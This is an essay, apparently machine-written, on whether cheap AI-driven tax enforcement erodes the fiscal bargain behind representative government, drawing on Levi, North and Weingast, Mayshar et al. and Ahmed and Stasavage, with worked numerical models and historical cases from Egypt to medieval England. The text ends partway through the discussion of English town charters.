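# Cheap AI tax enforcement and the bargain between rulers and taxpayers

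## The fiscal bargain: why a ruler who struggles to collect taxes may share power

In a fiscal bargain, which some writers call a fiscal contract, taxpayers comply with tax demands and the ruler gives them services, rights or a say in policy in return. A ruler here is anyone who controls tax collection, from a medieval king to an elected executive.

Political scientists and economic historians use the idea mainly to explain representation, meaning institutions through which taxpayers or citizens can approve, refuse or shape taxes and spending. They argue, roughly, that a king needed his subjects' money, but taking it by force was slow and expensive. So he asked for their consent, and they wanted something in return. Where this process went furthest, a legislature gained the power of the purse, which is the right to refuse the ruler taxes or spending.

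The standard cases are the English Parliament's fights with the Stuart kings in the seventeenth century and the American colonists' revolt in the 1770s against taxes voted by a legislature in which they had no seats. In *How Does Taxation Affect the Quality of Governance?* (2007), the political scientist Mick Moore describes both as foundational to mainstream Anglo-American accounts of how representative government arose. In the earlier *Revenue, State Formation and Quality of Governance*, he named the general claim the "fiscal (social) contract proposition", which holds that states dependent on broad taxes, rather than other revenue, tend towards accountable and representative government. Moore fairly qualifies this summary with the words "very crudely".

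If rulers bargained partly because taxes were expensive to collect, software that makes collection cheap could give them less reason to bargain. How much less depends on how the bargain works.

### What collecting a tax involves

Suppose a king wants a tenth of a cloth merchant's yearly profit. His officials first have to find out what the profit was. The merchant knows what he sold and for how much, but the officials don't, and he has good reason to hide it from them. Transparency of income is how accurately a ruler can tell what a taxpayer produced or earned, not how open the government is. To find out what the merchant earned, the king can send inspectors to count bolts of cloth, pay informers, or make the merchant's customers report what they paid him. Modern tax authorities rely heavily on this last method, called third-party reporting, in which employers, banks, buyers or online platforms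 tell the authority about someone else's income.

Assessors must next determine the tax base, which is the income, property or transactions the ruler taxes. To tax a merchant's profit, for example, they have to decide which receipts to count and which costs the merchant may deduct. Assessors need training and pay, and an underpaid assessor may take a bribe to record a smaller base.

Collectors may also steal some of the money merchants pay before it reaches the treasury, so the king needs more officials to watch them. Withholding simplifies collection because an employer deducts the tax before paying workers, and the state deals with one payer instead of hundreds.

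Some people will still refuse to pay. They hide stock, move away, go to court, riot or take up arms, and the ruler has to pay for judges, prisons and soldiers. Enforcement cost is everything the ruler spends to find taxable income, assess the tax, collect it and deal with resistance.

States differ enormously in how well they do these jobs. A state's tax capacity is the share of income it can collect with its staff, information and legal powers. Besley and Persson (2013), in *Taxation and Development*, treat the growth of tax revenue as the central question of their field. Moore ranks eight historical sources of state revenue by the organisational effort they demand. Broad taxation of citizens and firms demands the most, because it requires a reasonably honest career service and reliable records of who owns and earns what. Oil and mineral exports and foreign aid rank near the bottom. A government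 that relies mainly on such income and depends little on taxing its population is called a rentier state, and it can avoid much of the bargaining.

Not knowing people's incomes can restrain a ruler even where no parliament exists. *No Taxation without Administration* models a Crown that faces no institutional limits but lacks good information about its subjects' wealth. In the model, rebels who expect to lose suffer heavily for rebelling, so their revolt is believable evidence that the tax is too high, and the Crown may do better by lowering it. The rich occasionally join the revolt to get the lower tax too. A Crown that could observe incomes directly would have much less need to learn from revolts, which suggests that better information could harm subjects even in a state that never bargained with them.

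### Levi's revenue-seeking ruler

In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi built a theory of the state on the assumption that rulers try to raise as much revenue as they can. Constraints stop them from taking everything.

One constraint is relative bargaining power, which depends on who controls the things the other side needs, such as soldiers, wealth and political support. Another is transaction costs, the expense of negotiating a tax, measuring what people earn, monitoring taxpayers and collectors, and punishing cheats. Enforcement accounts for most of these costs. The remaining constraint is the ruler's discount rate, or how little the ruler cares about future income compared with income now. A king who expects to keep the throne for thirty years has more reason to leave merchants enough capital to trade again next year than a king who may lose a war by autumn.

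Levi calls rule of this kind predatory, in a technical sense that also applies to governments without a king. *A predatory democracy?*, an essay on taxation in classical Athens, treats the politicians and the poor majority as the party that extracts revenue and the rich as the party that bargains. It argues that the Athenians chose and organised their taxes in ways that economised on transaction costs. So enforcement cost affects which taxes a government picks as well as how much it raises.

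A ruler who wants revenue and finds force expensive benefits when taxpayers pay without much coercion. Levi calls this quasi-voluntary compliance. People pay because the bargain seems fair and others are paying too, but those who don't pay can be punished. Levi's term concerns why people pay, whereas American officials use the similar phrase "voluntary compliance" without referring to motive. According to *What Does Voluntary Tax Compliance Mean?*, they mean only that taxpayers do what the law requires without direct compulsion from the tax agency, and the US Tax Court has dismissed the idea that payment is therefore optional as "arrogant sophistry".

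Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, distinguishes three attitudes toward government that can lie behind the same tax payment. Someone who thinks the government is neither trustworthy nor legitimate pays only under coercion. Someone who thinks it is trustworthy, because it keeps its promises and treats people fairly, pays if she also believes it will make free-riders pay. Someone who thinks it is both trustworthy and legitimate pays without coercion or assurance that others will pay.

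Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009) argue in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* that legitimacy lowers the cost of governing because a ruler whom people trust can rely less on coercion and monitoring. That gives rulers a reason to earn legitimacy, and cheap monitoring would weaken that reason. But monitoring can only partly replace consent. Some people pay as long as free-riders pay too, and better detection of cheats gives them a reason to comply more willingly. A trusted government that adopts better detection could therefore end up with more consent than before.

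It is hard to say how many people fall into each group. Levi, Audrey Sacks and Tom Tyler used survey data from African countries to test the link between trustworthy government and compliance. The data measured people's stated willingness to pay taxes but not what they paid. Levi calls the empirical difficulty of separating the three conditions "overwhelming".

### An illustration with numbers

Some invented figures illustrate the role of enforcement cost. The direction of change matters more than the amounts.

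Taxpayers earn 100 between them, and the ruler demands 30. If the ruler tries to take it by force, taxpayers hide 40% of their income, so the ruler collects only 18. Enforcement costs 6, which leaves the ruler with 12. This is the ruler's outside option, meaning what a side gets if the two strike no bargain.

The ruler can instead ask for a grant, which costs only 1 to collect if taxpayers agree to it. The ruler also has to make concessions, such as letting an assembly inspect the accounts and dropping a policy that taxpayers dislike, and counts these as a loss of 4. A grant must therefore bring in at least 12 + 1 + 4 = 17 before the ruler prefers it to force.

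If monitoring becomes cheap, taxpayers can hide only 10%, so the ruler collects 27 by force and nets 25 after spending 2 on enforcement. The smallest acceptable grant rises to 25 + 1 + 4 = 30, which is the ruler's entire original demand.

| | Costly monitoring | Cheap monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tax demanded | 30 | 30 |
| Share of income that taxpayers hide | 40% | 10% |
| Tax received by force | 18 | 27 |
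| Enforcement cost | 6 | 2 |
| Ruler's net income from force | 12 | 25 |
| Collection cost with consent | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of concessions to the ruler | 4 | 4 |
| Smallest grant the ruler will accept | 17 | 30 |

The smallest grant the ruler would accept is D(1 − h) − E + C + K, where D is the demand, h is the hidden share, E is the enforcement cost, C is the cost of collecting with consent, and K is the cost of the concessions.

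The same figures can be used to measure the taxpayers' leverage, meaning the concessions they can win because the ruler would do worse without their cooperation. Suppose they offer to pay the full 30 willingly in return for concessions. If monitoring is costly, the ruler could grant concessions worth as much as 17 and still match the 12 from force. If monitoring is cheap, the limit is 4. An assembly that merely makes taxes predictable might cost the ruler little enough to survive the move to cheap monitoring. A veto over war would probably cost more than 4, and a ruler who considers only revenue would stop offering it.

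Taxpayers also compare a deal with what they would lose to forced collection. This example assumes that the concessions are worth 4 to them and ignores what they spend on hiding income. When monitoring is costly, force takes 18 from them, so they gain from any grant below 22, while the ruler gains from any grant above 17. When monitoring is cheap, force takes 27, so they gain from any grant below 31, while the ruler gains only from a grant above 30. The range of grants that benefit both sides shrinks from 5 to 1.

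All of that shrinkage comes from the fall in enforcement cost from 6 to 2, which means that avoiding conflict saves less. The fall in hiding shifts 9 from taxpayers to the ruler whether or not they reach an agreement. AI could cause either fall without the other. A system that finds hidden income but still needs many bailiffs to collect the tax would mostly change the terms of the bargain. One that automates collection without finding more income would mostly reduce what the two sides gain by bargaining.

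The example simplifies several things. Income stays at 100 however hard the ruler presses for taxes, though people work and invest less when they expect to lose the proceeds. The ruler's demand stays at 30, though a ruler who can easily see what people produce, such as a harvest standing in a field, might ask for more. The example also assumes that nobody can leave and that everyone keeps their word.

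### Assets that can leave

Bates and Lien (1985) argue in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government* that a government in need of revenue may defer to citizens' policy preferences to make them more willing to pay taxes. Citizens get a better bargain the more easily they can move their assets elsewhere.

Suppose a ruler has two taxpayers, a merchant with goods worth 100 that he could move to another port and a landowner with land worth 100. The ruler taxes both at 10% a year and receives 20. He wants to fight a war that both oppose equally. If he goes ahead, the merchant ships half his goods abroad, and the ruler's income from him falls from 10 to 5. The landowner cannot move his land, so the ruler still collects 10 from him. Giving in to the merchant is therefore worth 5 a year to the ruler, and giving in to the landowner is worth nothing. More generally, if the tax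 rate is t and a concession keeps an extra ΔB of assets within the ruler's reach, the concession is worth t × ΔB in revenue, where ΔB is zero for an immobile asset.

The bargain therefore depends on the tax base shrinking when the ruler ignores its owners and holding up when he listens. Owners can most obviously shrink it by moving across a border, but they can also withdraw from taxed activity. A farmer can plant less, a doctor can retire early, and an investor can hold cash. In the working version of their paper, Bates and Lien describe people using the market to "defect" from the state that taxes them. The ruler must also need the money, because with enough oil revenue he could let the merchant go.

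The merchant in the example wins even though the ruler knows exactly what he owns, because he can move his wealth elsewhere. A peasant who buries grain can hide his wealth but cannot take it anywhere. Cheap monitoring directly makes it harder to hide wealth, but it makes it harder to move wealth out of reach only to the extent that the state can follow assets abroad or stop them at the border. Wage earners who cannot easily move or stop working therefore have more to lose from cheap monitoring than people with portable capital.

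The bargain gives political influence to the owners of movable assets in particular. Bates and Lien describe specific fractions of the private sector gaining control over public policy, and they present their model as explaining the limitations of political democracy as well as its origins. *Democratic spillovers* (Silve 2015) examines this limitation with a model in which a rent-seeking elite runs the state and keeps a share of the tax revenue. When ordinary people can take their labour abroad, the elite has to restrain itself and the regime becomes more inclusive. But when only the elite can move, its members put their wealth in another country and raise taxes on everyone else.

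Silve uses the contrast to address why more mobile capital went together with a stronger Parliament in seventeenth-century England, but often with autocracy in Latin America in the later twentieth century. Silve suggests that the English assembly represented the owners of mobile wealth, whereas a Latin American one would have represented mostly people without any, so capital owners there preferred informal ties with the government. Silve pairs a formal model with this plausible account but doesn't test it against data. Still, the model narrows the Bates and Lien result. People with mobile wealth gain a say, and the rest of the population benefits only if its interests happen to match theirs or if it can leave too.

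### Making a ruler's promises believable

Suppose the merchant strikes a bargain and pays his taxes, but the king goes to war the next year anyway. Nothing described so far would stop him. North and Weingast (1989) argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* that a ruler can often raise more revenue by promising taxpayers some security, but may have no incentive to keep the promise once he has the money. Taxpayers who foresee this will offer less.

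James I's sale of titles is a small example. He offered the rank of baronet at £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number. By 1614 the sales had brought in £90,000. Then he cut the price and sold more than he had promised, and by 1622 a baronetcy cost £220.

James's loans followed the same pattern. In 1617 he raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the year was up, he paid the interest, refused to return the principal and demanded a renewal. The Crown paid no interest for several years and lowered the rate to 8% on its own authority. The lenders got their principal back in 1628. The early Stuarts obtained most of their loans by threat, so the loans came to resemble taxes that needed no consent from Parliament.

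A ruler who cheats his lenders will struggle to borrow again, which gives him a reason to repay them. North and Weingast describe two situations in which this concern for reputation fails to restrain him. The first is a war that threatens his throne, when he will give up almost any amount of future money to get money now. In Levi's terms, his discount rate is high. The second is when he finds another source of funds. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France seized the wealth of the Templars, a military order, in similar circumstances. In both cases the ruler's outside option improved and his old partners lost their protection. A sudden fall in the cost of tax enforcement would also improve a ruler's outside option, but through administration rather than new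 lenders.

The remedy North and Weingast describe is an institution that limits the ruler's control over the decision. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary, only Parliament could raise new taxes. It could also veto spending, and soon gained the right to audit it. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will. From 1693, Parliament assigned a specific new tax to pay the interest on each new long-term loan, which left the king little discretion over whether lenders were paid.

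Written rules like these hold only if they are self-enforcing, meaning that each side still wants to keep them after the deal is made. North and Weingast give two reasons why the Crown did. Parliament had removed two kings, Charles I and James II, and could threaten to remove another. It also voted enough tax to put the government on a sound financial footing and let William fight a major war with France, so the king had more money under the arrangement than he would have had without it.

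Their evidence is the market for government debt. On the eve of the Revolution, the government owed about £1 million, and the Crown could borrow only small sums for short periods at rates between 6% and 30%. By 1697 the debt was nearly £17 million, or around 40% of national product. Interest rates fell from 14% on the first long-term loans in the early 1690s to between 6% and 8% by the end of the decade and 3% in the 1730s. Lenders offering far more money at falling rates must have thought the risk had gone down.

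That strongly suggests that something made the government a safer borrower, but it is weaker evidence that Parliament's veto was the whole cause. Five years after the Revolution the government was still paying 14% interest, so lenders either took time to trust the new rules or responded to other things as well. The later Stuarts had also borrowed substantial sums, over a million pounds before a partial default in 1672. David Stasavage, in *Credible Commitment*, finds the argument compelling but incomplete. Stasavage argues that adding institutions with a veto should raise credibility on average, but that it is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that a government with only one such institution can sometimes make its promises believable.

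If a ruler can make a credible commitment, taxpayers can use their leverage to get a standing body that can refuse the next request for money, rather than a favour the ruler can withdraw once the need for money passes. Moore cites an estimate that Parliament authorised about a quarter of the English Crown's revenue between 1560 and 1640, and 97% between 1689 and 1714. In the earlier period the Crown could often work around Parliament. Higher customs duties, which it collected without Parliament's consent, almost made it solvent in the 1630s, and solvency would have let it rule without calling Parliament at all. Parliament's control of revenue also mattered in part because the king lacked the military force to do without it. North and Weingast say the opposition would probably have lost the civil war of the 1640s if the English king had possessed a standing army, as the French and Spanish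 kings did.

### The argument about AI

Put together, these theories support a worry about AI that needs four premises:

1. Costly tax collection gave taxpayers leverage over rulers.
2. That leverage helped produce representation, and it still helps sustain it.
3. AI greatly lowers enforcement cost.
4. No other source of leverage makes up for the loss.

The conclusion is that cheap AI enforcement would leave citizens with less power over their governments. Someone who rejects any one of the four premises can reject this conclusion.

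The theories in this section mostly concern the claim that taxpayers had leverage because taxes were costly to collect. The claim follows from the theories' assumptions, but only historical evidence can show whether assemblies arose where taxes were hard to collect.

The second premise depends heavily on the word "sustain", because parliaments might have begun as a concession in exchange for tax revenue and now rest on something else, such as elections, courts or habit. Moore gives reasons to think that the tax bargain has weakened. Seventeenth-century governments spent most of their money on war, so taxpayers had a fairly simple interest in controlling it. A modern voter may be a taxpayer, a pensioner and a public employee at once, and it is hard to predict which of these roles will decide her vote. Tax systems now contain so many separate taxes and exemptions that a large company often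 gains more by negotiating alone than by joining other taxpayers to make demands. If tax leverage does little to sustain representation today, losing it would do limited damage. Moore's observations could also support a more pessimistic reading, in which taxpayers have already lost much of their capacity to bargain as a group.

*The Smarter State?* (Agrawal and Fox, 2026), a study of American state and local finance, concludes that AI relaxes long-standing limits on information and administration in taxation. This conclusion applies fairly well to the cost of finding income and assessing tax, but less well to the cost of dealing with resistance, since a refusal to pay can still lead to street protests. The illustration above assumed that enforcement cost falls by two-thirds, but the theory doesn't guarantee a fall of that size.

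The hardest premise to establish is that nothing makes up for the loss, because it covers every other kind of power citizens hold. They can vote, strike, emigrate, stop investing or refuse to fight. Parliament's threat to depose a king, for example, did not depend on anyone's ability to hide income. People who worry about AI and democracy tend to expect several of these powers to weaken together. A forum essay, *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, points to cheap surveillance, production that relies less on human labour, and autonomous weapons under central control. If all three arrive, the premise looks much stronger, but tax enforcement would then be one of several causes of citizens' lost power, and possibly a minor one.

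A separate claim is often made alongside this argument. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) suggests that AI systems may come to generate a large share of output and tax revenue, so that states rely less on their citizens' productivity. Cheap enforcement, by contrast, makes citizens' income easier to tax. The two changes can give a ruler opposite incentives. In the illustration, cheap monitoring raises the ruler's net income from taxpayers from 12 to 25, so a ruler who depends on that income has more reason than before to keep them healthy, educated and at work, even while granting them less say. A ruler who lives on the taxes of a few automated firms loses this reason to invest in citizens as well as the reason to share power with them.

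## How much a ruler can take when production is visible

In the illustration with invented figures, a fall in hidden income moved money from taxpayers to the ruler whether or not the two sides struck a bargain. Mayshar, Moav and Neeman (2017) study this effect on its own in *Geography, Transparency, and Institutions*. The ruler in their model already has a monopoly of force and faces no rival, but his ability to tell a lazy farmer from an unlucky one varies.

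### The farmer, the ruler and the signal

Each year a farmer decides whether to work hard. His plot yields a high harvest, H, if he works hard and natural conditions are good, and a low harvest, L, otherwise. Conditions are good with probability p. The ruler sees the harvest but not the effort or the conditions, so a low harvest could be due to either idleness or bad luck.

The ruler also gets a signal about the conditions, such as the height of a river flood. The signal is correct with probability q. At q = 0.5 it is no better than a coin toss, and at q = 1 it is always right. Mayshar and colleagues use q to measure the transparency of farming.

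The ruler can motivate the farmer with a bonus after each good harvest. He can also threaten to evict a farmer who brings in a poor harvest when the signal indicated a good year. An evicted farmer becomes a servant in town and earns only his keep. Eviction also hurts the ruler, who loses output while he finds and trains a replacement.

Mayshar and colleagues assign numerical values to this model, using one average yearly crop (about 1.5 tons of grain) as the unit. They set H = 1.1, L = 0.6 and p = 0.8, so harvests fail about one year in five. Subsistence costs m = 0.5, and hard work costs a further γ = 0.1. The farmer values next year's income at δ = 0.75 of this year's, which fits the interest rate of one-third customary on ancient grain loans. Replacing a farmer costs the ruler two average crops (x = 2).

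Suppose first that the ruler uses only rewards. He pays a basic wage of 0.6 to cover subsistence and effort. Hard work costs the farmer 0.1 and earns him a bonus in four years out of five, so the bonus must be 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125. The farmer's average income is then 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.7, which leaves him a surplus of 0.1 above his costs. The ruler keeps the other 0.3 of the crop.

If the ruler adds the threat of eviction, an idle farmer risks losing his plot and all his future bonuses. A smaller bonus is now enough to keep him working. The ruler's average yearly saving on bonuses is

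S = pqδγ / [1 − δ(p + q − 2pq)]

and the two sides' average incomes are:

| Policy | Farmer's income | Ruler's income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards only | m + 2γ | p(H − L) + L − m − 2γ |
| Rewards and eviction | m + 2γ − S | p(H − L) + L − m − 2γ + S − (1 − p)(1 − q)x |

The last term in the ruler's income is the average yearly cost of evictions. The ruler adds the threat once S exceeds that cost, which happens at about q = 0.84 with these numbers.

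| Accuracy of the signal (q) | Yearly chance that a hard-working farmer loses his plot | Farmer's surplus | Ruler's income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.84 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| Just above 0.84 | 3.2% | 0.035 | 0.300 |
| 0.90 | 2.0% | 0.033 | 0.327 |
| 0.95 | 1.0% | 0.031 | 0.349 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.029 | 0.371 |

The first and last rows are the easiest to compare because in both, the ruler evicts nobody who works hard and the plot produces an average crop of 1. But the farmer's surplus is 0.10 when the ruler sees poorly and about 0.03 when he sees perfectly. The difference, roughly 100 kilograms of grain a year, goes to the ruler. These farmers have no assembly and no vote, so everything they have above their costs comes from what the ruler doesn't know.

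Farmers' land is also more secure when the ruler can't see production well. Below the threshold he never evicts anyone, so Mayshar and colleagues regard the farmers as owners of their land in practice. The ruler offers this security because he would otherwise make too many expensive mistakes, whereas in North and Weingast's account he offers it because people will lend more to a ruler they trust.

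### Wrongful evictions

The contract makes idleness not worth the risk, so every farmer in the model works hard and everyone the ruler evicts is innocent. A farmer loses his plot when conditions on it were bad (probability 1 − p) and the signal wrongly showed them as good (probability 1 − q). Just above the threshold, each farmer is evicted about one year in 31.

The ruler would rather not carry out these evictions, since he loses two crops with each one. Mayshar and colleagues assume that he does so anyway because he deals with many farmers year after year, and they would stop believing the threat if he spared one of them. In the model, he gives the bonuses he promised for the same reason. These assumptions fit James I poorly, because he broke his word to lenders and baronets.

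Mistakes make the switch to eviction wasteful. At the threshold, the farmer's surplus drops by 0.065 and the ruler gains nothing, because wrongful evictions cost him as much as he saves on bonuses. As the signal improves from there, the ruler gains mostly by making fewer mistakes, and the farmer has already lost nearly all he is going to lose.

I would not read too much into the sudden drop, though.

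Mayshar and colleagues mostly let the ruler choose between evicting every suspect and evicting none. If he could instead evict a fraction of suspects by lot, then with the same numbers the farmer's surplus would start to decline gradually near q = 0.63. If the ruler lost one crop instead of two when replacing a farmer, the switch between the two policies would come at about q = 0.71. A ruler who loses less by punishing will therefore act on worse information, and more innocent people will suffer.

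In another version of the model, the ruler has to pay for monitoring. He monitors and punishes only if monitoring is accurate enough and cheap enough. This version is closest to the worry about AI, which could make monitoring both more accurate and cheaper.

### Governors who know more than the king

Few kings deal with farmers directly. Mayshar and colleagues add a governor to their model, who collects from the farmers in a district and passes revenue to the king. In a good year the governor may claim the harvest was bad and keep the difference. The king has his own signal about each district, and he can dismiss a governor who reports a bad year when the signal indicated a good one.

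Suppose a district yields revenue of 100 in a good year and 60 in a bad one. A king with a poor signal of which kind of year it was receives 60 every year, while the governor keeps the extra 40 in good years and never loses his post. If the king has a perfect signal instead, and the chance of a good year and the value for patience stay as before, the governor's share in a good year falls to about 12 and the king's average revenue rises from 60 to about 83. The governor loses income and independence, but the farmers may notice no change.

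Who gains from visible production depends on who can see it. If only local officials can, they gain at the farmers' expense and can resist the central government. If the king can see it too, he gains at the expense of both the officials and the farmers.

### Egypt and Mesopotamia

Mayshar and colleagues apply the model to three farming regions of the ancient Near East, mainly between the late fourth and the second millennium BCE.

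Egypt is the paper's case of high transparency at every level. The Nile flooded the valley each summer, and farmers sowed in the wet soil it left. The flood's size varied greatly from year to year, but within a year conditions were much the same across each irrigation basin. Officials recorded the peak flood as early as the third millennium BCE, and in the Middle Ages the government used flood gauges to work out how much tax to expect. The pharaoh nominally owned all the land, and the few surviving private leases ran for a single year. In the early Old Kingdom, the king could remove governors from their posts, and their sons did not inherit them. A central state formed around 3000 BCE and proved very durable.

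Farming in southern Mesopotamia depended on canals. The rivers ran low when farmers needed water and high when floods could ruin the harvest, so managers with detailed local knowledge had to ration and divert the flow. City elites could therefore watch the farmers closely, but a distant king depended on those elites. Sharecroppers worked the land, as the model predicts, and more than 30 major city-states arose. Sargon of Akkad united them in about 2350 BCE, but his state lasted less than two centuries and the next only one. Kings of individual cities usually governed alongside councils of elders and assemblies, whose members included landowners, merchants and artisans.

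Farming in northern Mesopotamia relied on rain. Because rainfall and terrain were uneven, even a nearby lord found it hard to judge harvests. A typical centre controlled land within about 5 kilometres. Tablets from the town of Nuzi, written in the mid-second millennium BCE, record many families who owned the land they farmed, although small owners often lost their land to rich ones through debt.

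The theory fits the three regions well, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it, which makes this a weak test. The researchers have no independent measure of q and infer it from geography. Few details of Egyptian tenancy survive, so they rely on descriptions of village life from the medieval period to the nineteenth century. They also count the southern elite's control of water as a kind of transparency. But someone who can cut off a farmer's water has power over him even without knowing anything about his harvest, so this case does little to separate the effect of information from that of force.

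A rival explanation for Egypt is that desert surrounds the Nile valley, so peasants who disliked the pharaoh had nowhere to go. This applies Bates and Lien's point about movable assets to people. Mayshar and colleagues accept that this fits Egypt but reply that it does not explain why northern and southern Mesopotamia differed.

Two other studies offer more demanding tests of the link between visible production and strong rulers, and both support it. Thilo Huning and Fabian Wahl found that medieval German territories were larger where soil quality was more uniform, and that the productivity of the land made no significant difference. Raul Sanchez de la Sierra studied armed groups in eastern Congo. When the price of coltan rose, rival groups stopped fighting and a single group took control in areas that mined it. A rise in the price of gold had no such effect. Coltan ore is bulky and hard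 to conceal, whereas miners can easily hide gold. *Historical Government* (Heldring 2025), a survey of research on early states, finds that their organisation varied widely and calls for more tests of the mechanisms that created them.

The model explains who held the land and how the crop was divided, but it does not explain representation. It assumes the ruler has a monopoly of force and leaves out war, public services, investment by farmers and assemblies. Mayshar and colleagues mention the councils of the Mesopotamian cities only in their historical discussion, where they suggest that would-be despots could not raise enough revenue without relying on what the local elite knew.

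### Councils as a source of information

In *Origins of Early Democracy*, Ahmed and Stasavage (2020) turn that suggestion into a general theory, arguing that rulers were more likely to govern jointly with a council where they found it hard to judge what people produced. A ruler who overestimates production provokes a revolt or drives people away, and one who underestimates it gives up revenue. In the model of a Crown without a parliament, the ruler learned about wealth from revolts, but a council can supply the same information with less bloodshed.

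Councillors have a reason to understate what their neighbours can pay. Stasavage (2020), in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, argues that they will tell the truth if they share an interest with the ruler, such as defence against raiders, and if both sides want to avoid a fight. Councillors can also have influence without a formal veto, because the ruler needs their information.

Ahmed and Stasavage test the theory on the Standard Cross Cultural Sample, a dataset that anthropologists compiled on societies around the world. They count a society as having a council if it had one at either the local or central level. About 60% of the 158 societies in their main comparison had one.

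No dataset records how much past rulers knew about harvests, so Ahmed and Stasavage use local variation in the land's potential yield as a proxy. They take estimates of the calories each area could produce without irrigation or added fertiliser, and calculate the standard deviation within a block of nine grid cells, each about 10 kilometres across. Where the standard deviation is high, knowing the yield in one valley helps little in predicting the yield in the next.

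Ahmed and Stasavage report a coefficient on variability of about 0.06, after accounting for region and basic geography, in *Origins of Early Democracy Appendix*. They measure variability on a scale close to logarithmic, so a doubling goes with a rise of roughly 4 percentage points in the chance of a council, and a tenfold increase with a rise of about 15 points. The association is real but modest, and most of the variation between societies has other causes.

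The result holds up well against some alternative explanations. The coefficient barely changes when Ahmed and Stasavage account for rivers, variation in rainfall and ruggedness. Rugged country might otherwise explain the councils, because soldiers struggle to reach people there. Ahmed and Stasavage also find that councils were more common where the new crops that spread between continents after 1492 had increased local variability the most. This helps answer the objection that a ruler would eventually get to know the land and dismiss the council.

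The association is less robust in other comparisons. When Ahmed and Stasavage compare only societies with the same principal crop, the estimate falls to about 0.05 and loses statistical significance, partly because the sample shrinks to 128. The association also differs by region. It is strong in Mesoamerica and the Andes and in the eastern Americas, but close to zero in Africa. Ahmed and Stasavage expected such differences, because in their theory variability matters only where people can credibly revolt or leave. That condition is reasonable, but without a measure of those threats in each region, it makes the theory harder to refute.

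The ability to leave seems to have mattered in its own right. Among Native American groups in western North America, Stasavage finds councils in more than three-quarters of those with 0.2 to 1 person per square mile, and in none of those with more than 25. People in densely populated areas have fewer places to go, but they are also easier to watch, so we can't tell from population density whether the ability to leave mattered more than how easily people could be watched.

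### Officials instead of councils

A ruler who lacks information can also send officials to collect it. About a third of the societies in the sample had bureaucrats, meaning full-time officials from outside the ruler's family. Societies with councils had considerably more variable land than societies without councils, but this difference almost disappeared where there were bureaucrats. Stasavage concludes that officials could take the place of a council, because a ruler with his own assessors had less need to ask a council for information.

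This is the closest historical parallel to the worry about AI. Ahmed and Stasavage note that their theory gives no reason for councils to last once the ruler no longer lacks information about production, and they name technology that makes production easier to observe as one thing that could provide it. But the evidence comes from comparing different societies at one time, not from following rulers who hired officials and then stopped calling their councils.

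Their appendix also reports a contrary result, that countries whose earlier societies had councils score about one point higher today on a seven-point scale of limits on the executive. Ahmed and Stasavage acknowledge that the match between past societies and the 73 modern countries is rough, but the result is tentative evidence that power-sharing can outlast the conditions that produced it. Stasavage argues that the order in which institutions develop matters, and that an established assembly may be able to control a bureaucracy that comes later.

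Newer evidence further complicates the idea that officials substitute for a council. Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues (2026), in *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time*, scored 40 cases from 31 past societies on how widely they shared power. Societies with merit-based bureaucracies tended to share power more, while those whose officials were the ruler's relatives and allies tended to be autocratic. Differences in bureaucracy accounted for about half the variation in the autocracy score among 31 cases. Part of this correlation may come from the definitions. Feinman and colleagues count a bureaucracy as more merit-based if its officials do not serve at the ruler's whim, and a ruler who cannot dismiss officials at will has already given up some power. These results are compatible with the earlier ones if officials replace a council only when they answer to the ruler alone.

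### China's land surveys and light taxes

Imperial China is Stasavage's main example of rule through officials. The *Tribute of Yu*, a text that probably dates from the fifth century BCE, tells how a legendary emperor toured nine provinces, noted the soil in each and set its tax quota accordingly. By the end of the fourteenth century, Ming officials were drawing "fish scale" maps, named for the shape of the plots. The maps recorded soil quality in fine local detail, and officials used them to tax plots at different rates. Europeans did not produce soil maps until the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The Domesday Book, England's eleventh-century survey of taxable wealth, has almost nothing on soil quality.

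Stasavage argues that rulers with such maps had less need to consult local society. The maps seem to have helped maintain autocracy in China rather than create it, since the Shang kings already ruled without any known council in the second millennium BCE. Stasavage suspects that early intensive farming made people easier to control, but accepts that nobody can be sure. The surveys also benefited taxpayers. Chinese scholars praised them as fair because a family on poor soil owed less than one on good soil.

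The emperors of the Qing, China's last dynasty, collected less tax than we would expect if visible production lets a ruler take more. Sng and Moriguchi find that the Chinese state taxed less per person than Japan's Tokugawa shoguns and provided fewer local public goods. After 1750 its revenue shrank even though the population grew.

In *Size and Dynastic Decline*, Sng (2011) attributes low official taxes to the size of the empire. The emperor could not supervise distant officials, who extorted money from taxpayers, especially those with little political influence. The emperor kept official taxes low so that taxes and extortion together would not cause a rebellion. Poor households could therefore pay heavily while the treasury received little. In the published version, Sng (2014) shows that the state taxed and governed regions far from Beijing the least.

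This limits the claim that land surveys made rulers strong, but it is consistent with the model of kings and governors. County officials could see the fields, but the central government in Beijing could not monitor the officials. Emperors tried to reduce the problem by moving officials between posts before they could build up local knowledge that the centre lacked. A tax system that reported directly to the capital would have removed much of the officials' opportunity to steal. Whether peasants gained would have depended on how much of that money the emperor took, since he would no longer have needed to leave room for his officials' extortion.

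## Did costly taxation produce representative assemblies?

Studies of early councils mostly compare different societies. Medieval England allows a closer test because its charters and tax rolls let researchers follow individual towns from before Parliament existed until the nineteenth century.

### English towns that collected their own taxes

After the Norman Conquest of 1066, English kings raised their regular yearly income through sheriffs, each of whom ran a county. As trade grew, the kings began to auction the post. The winner owed the king a fixed sum, called the farm, and kept whatever he collected above it. Most sheriffs held office for only a few years, so they had good reason to take as much as they could from merchants. They also knew little about commerce, which made them poor judges of merchants' disputes.

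Some towns offered to collect the king's taxes themselves. The king received £80 a year from Andover when royal officials collected it. According to its charter of 1205, the townspeople paid £15 more for the right to collect the money and another £10 to keep that right permanently. The king now received £105 and no longer needed a sheriff's men to collect it. This kind of charter, which historians call a Farm Grant, let townspeople choose their own tax collectors, judges and market officials.

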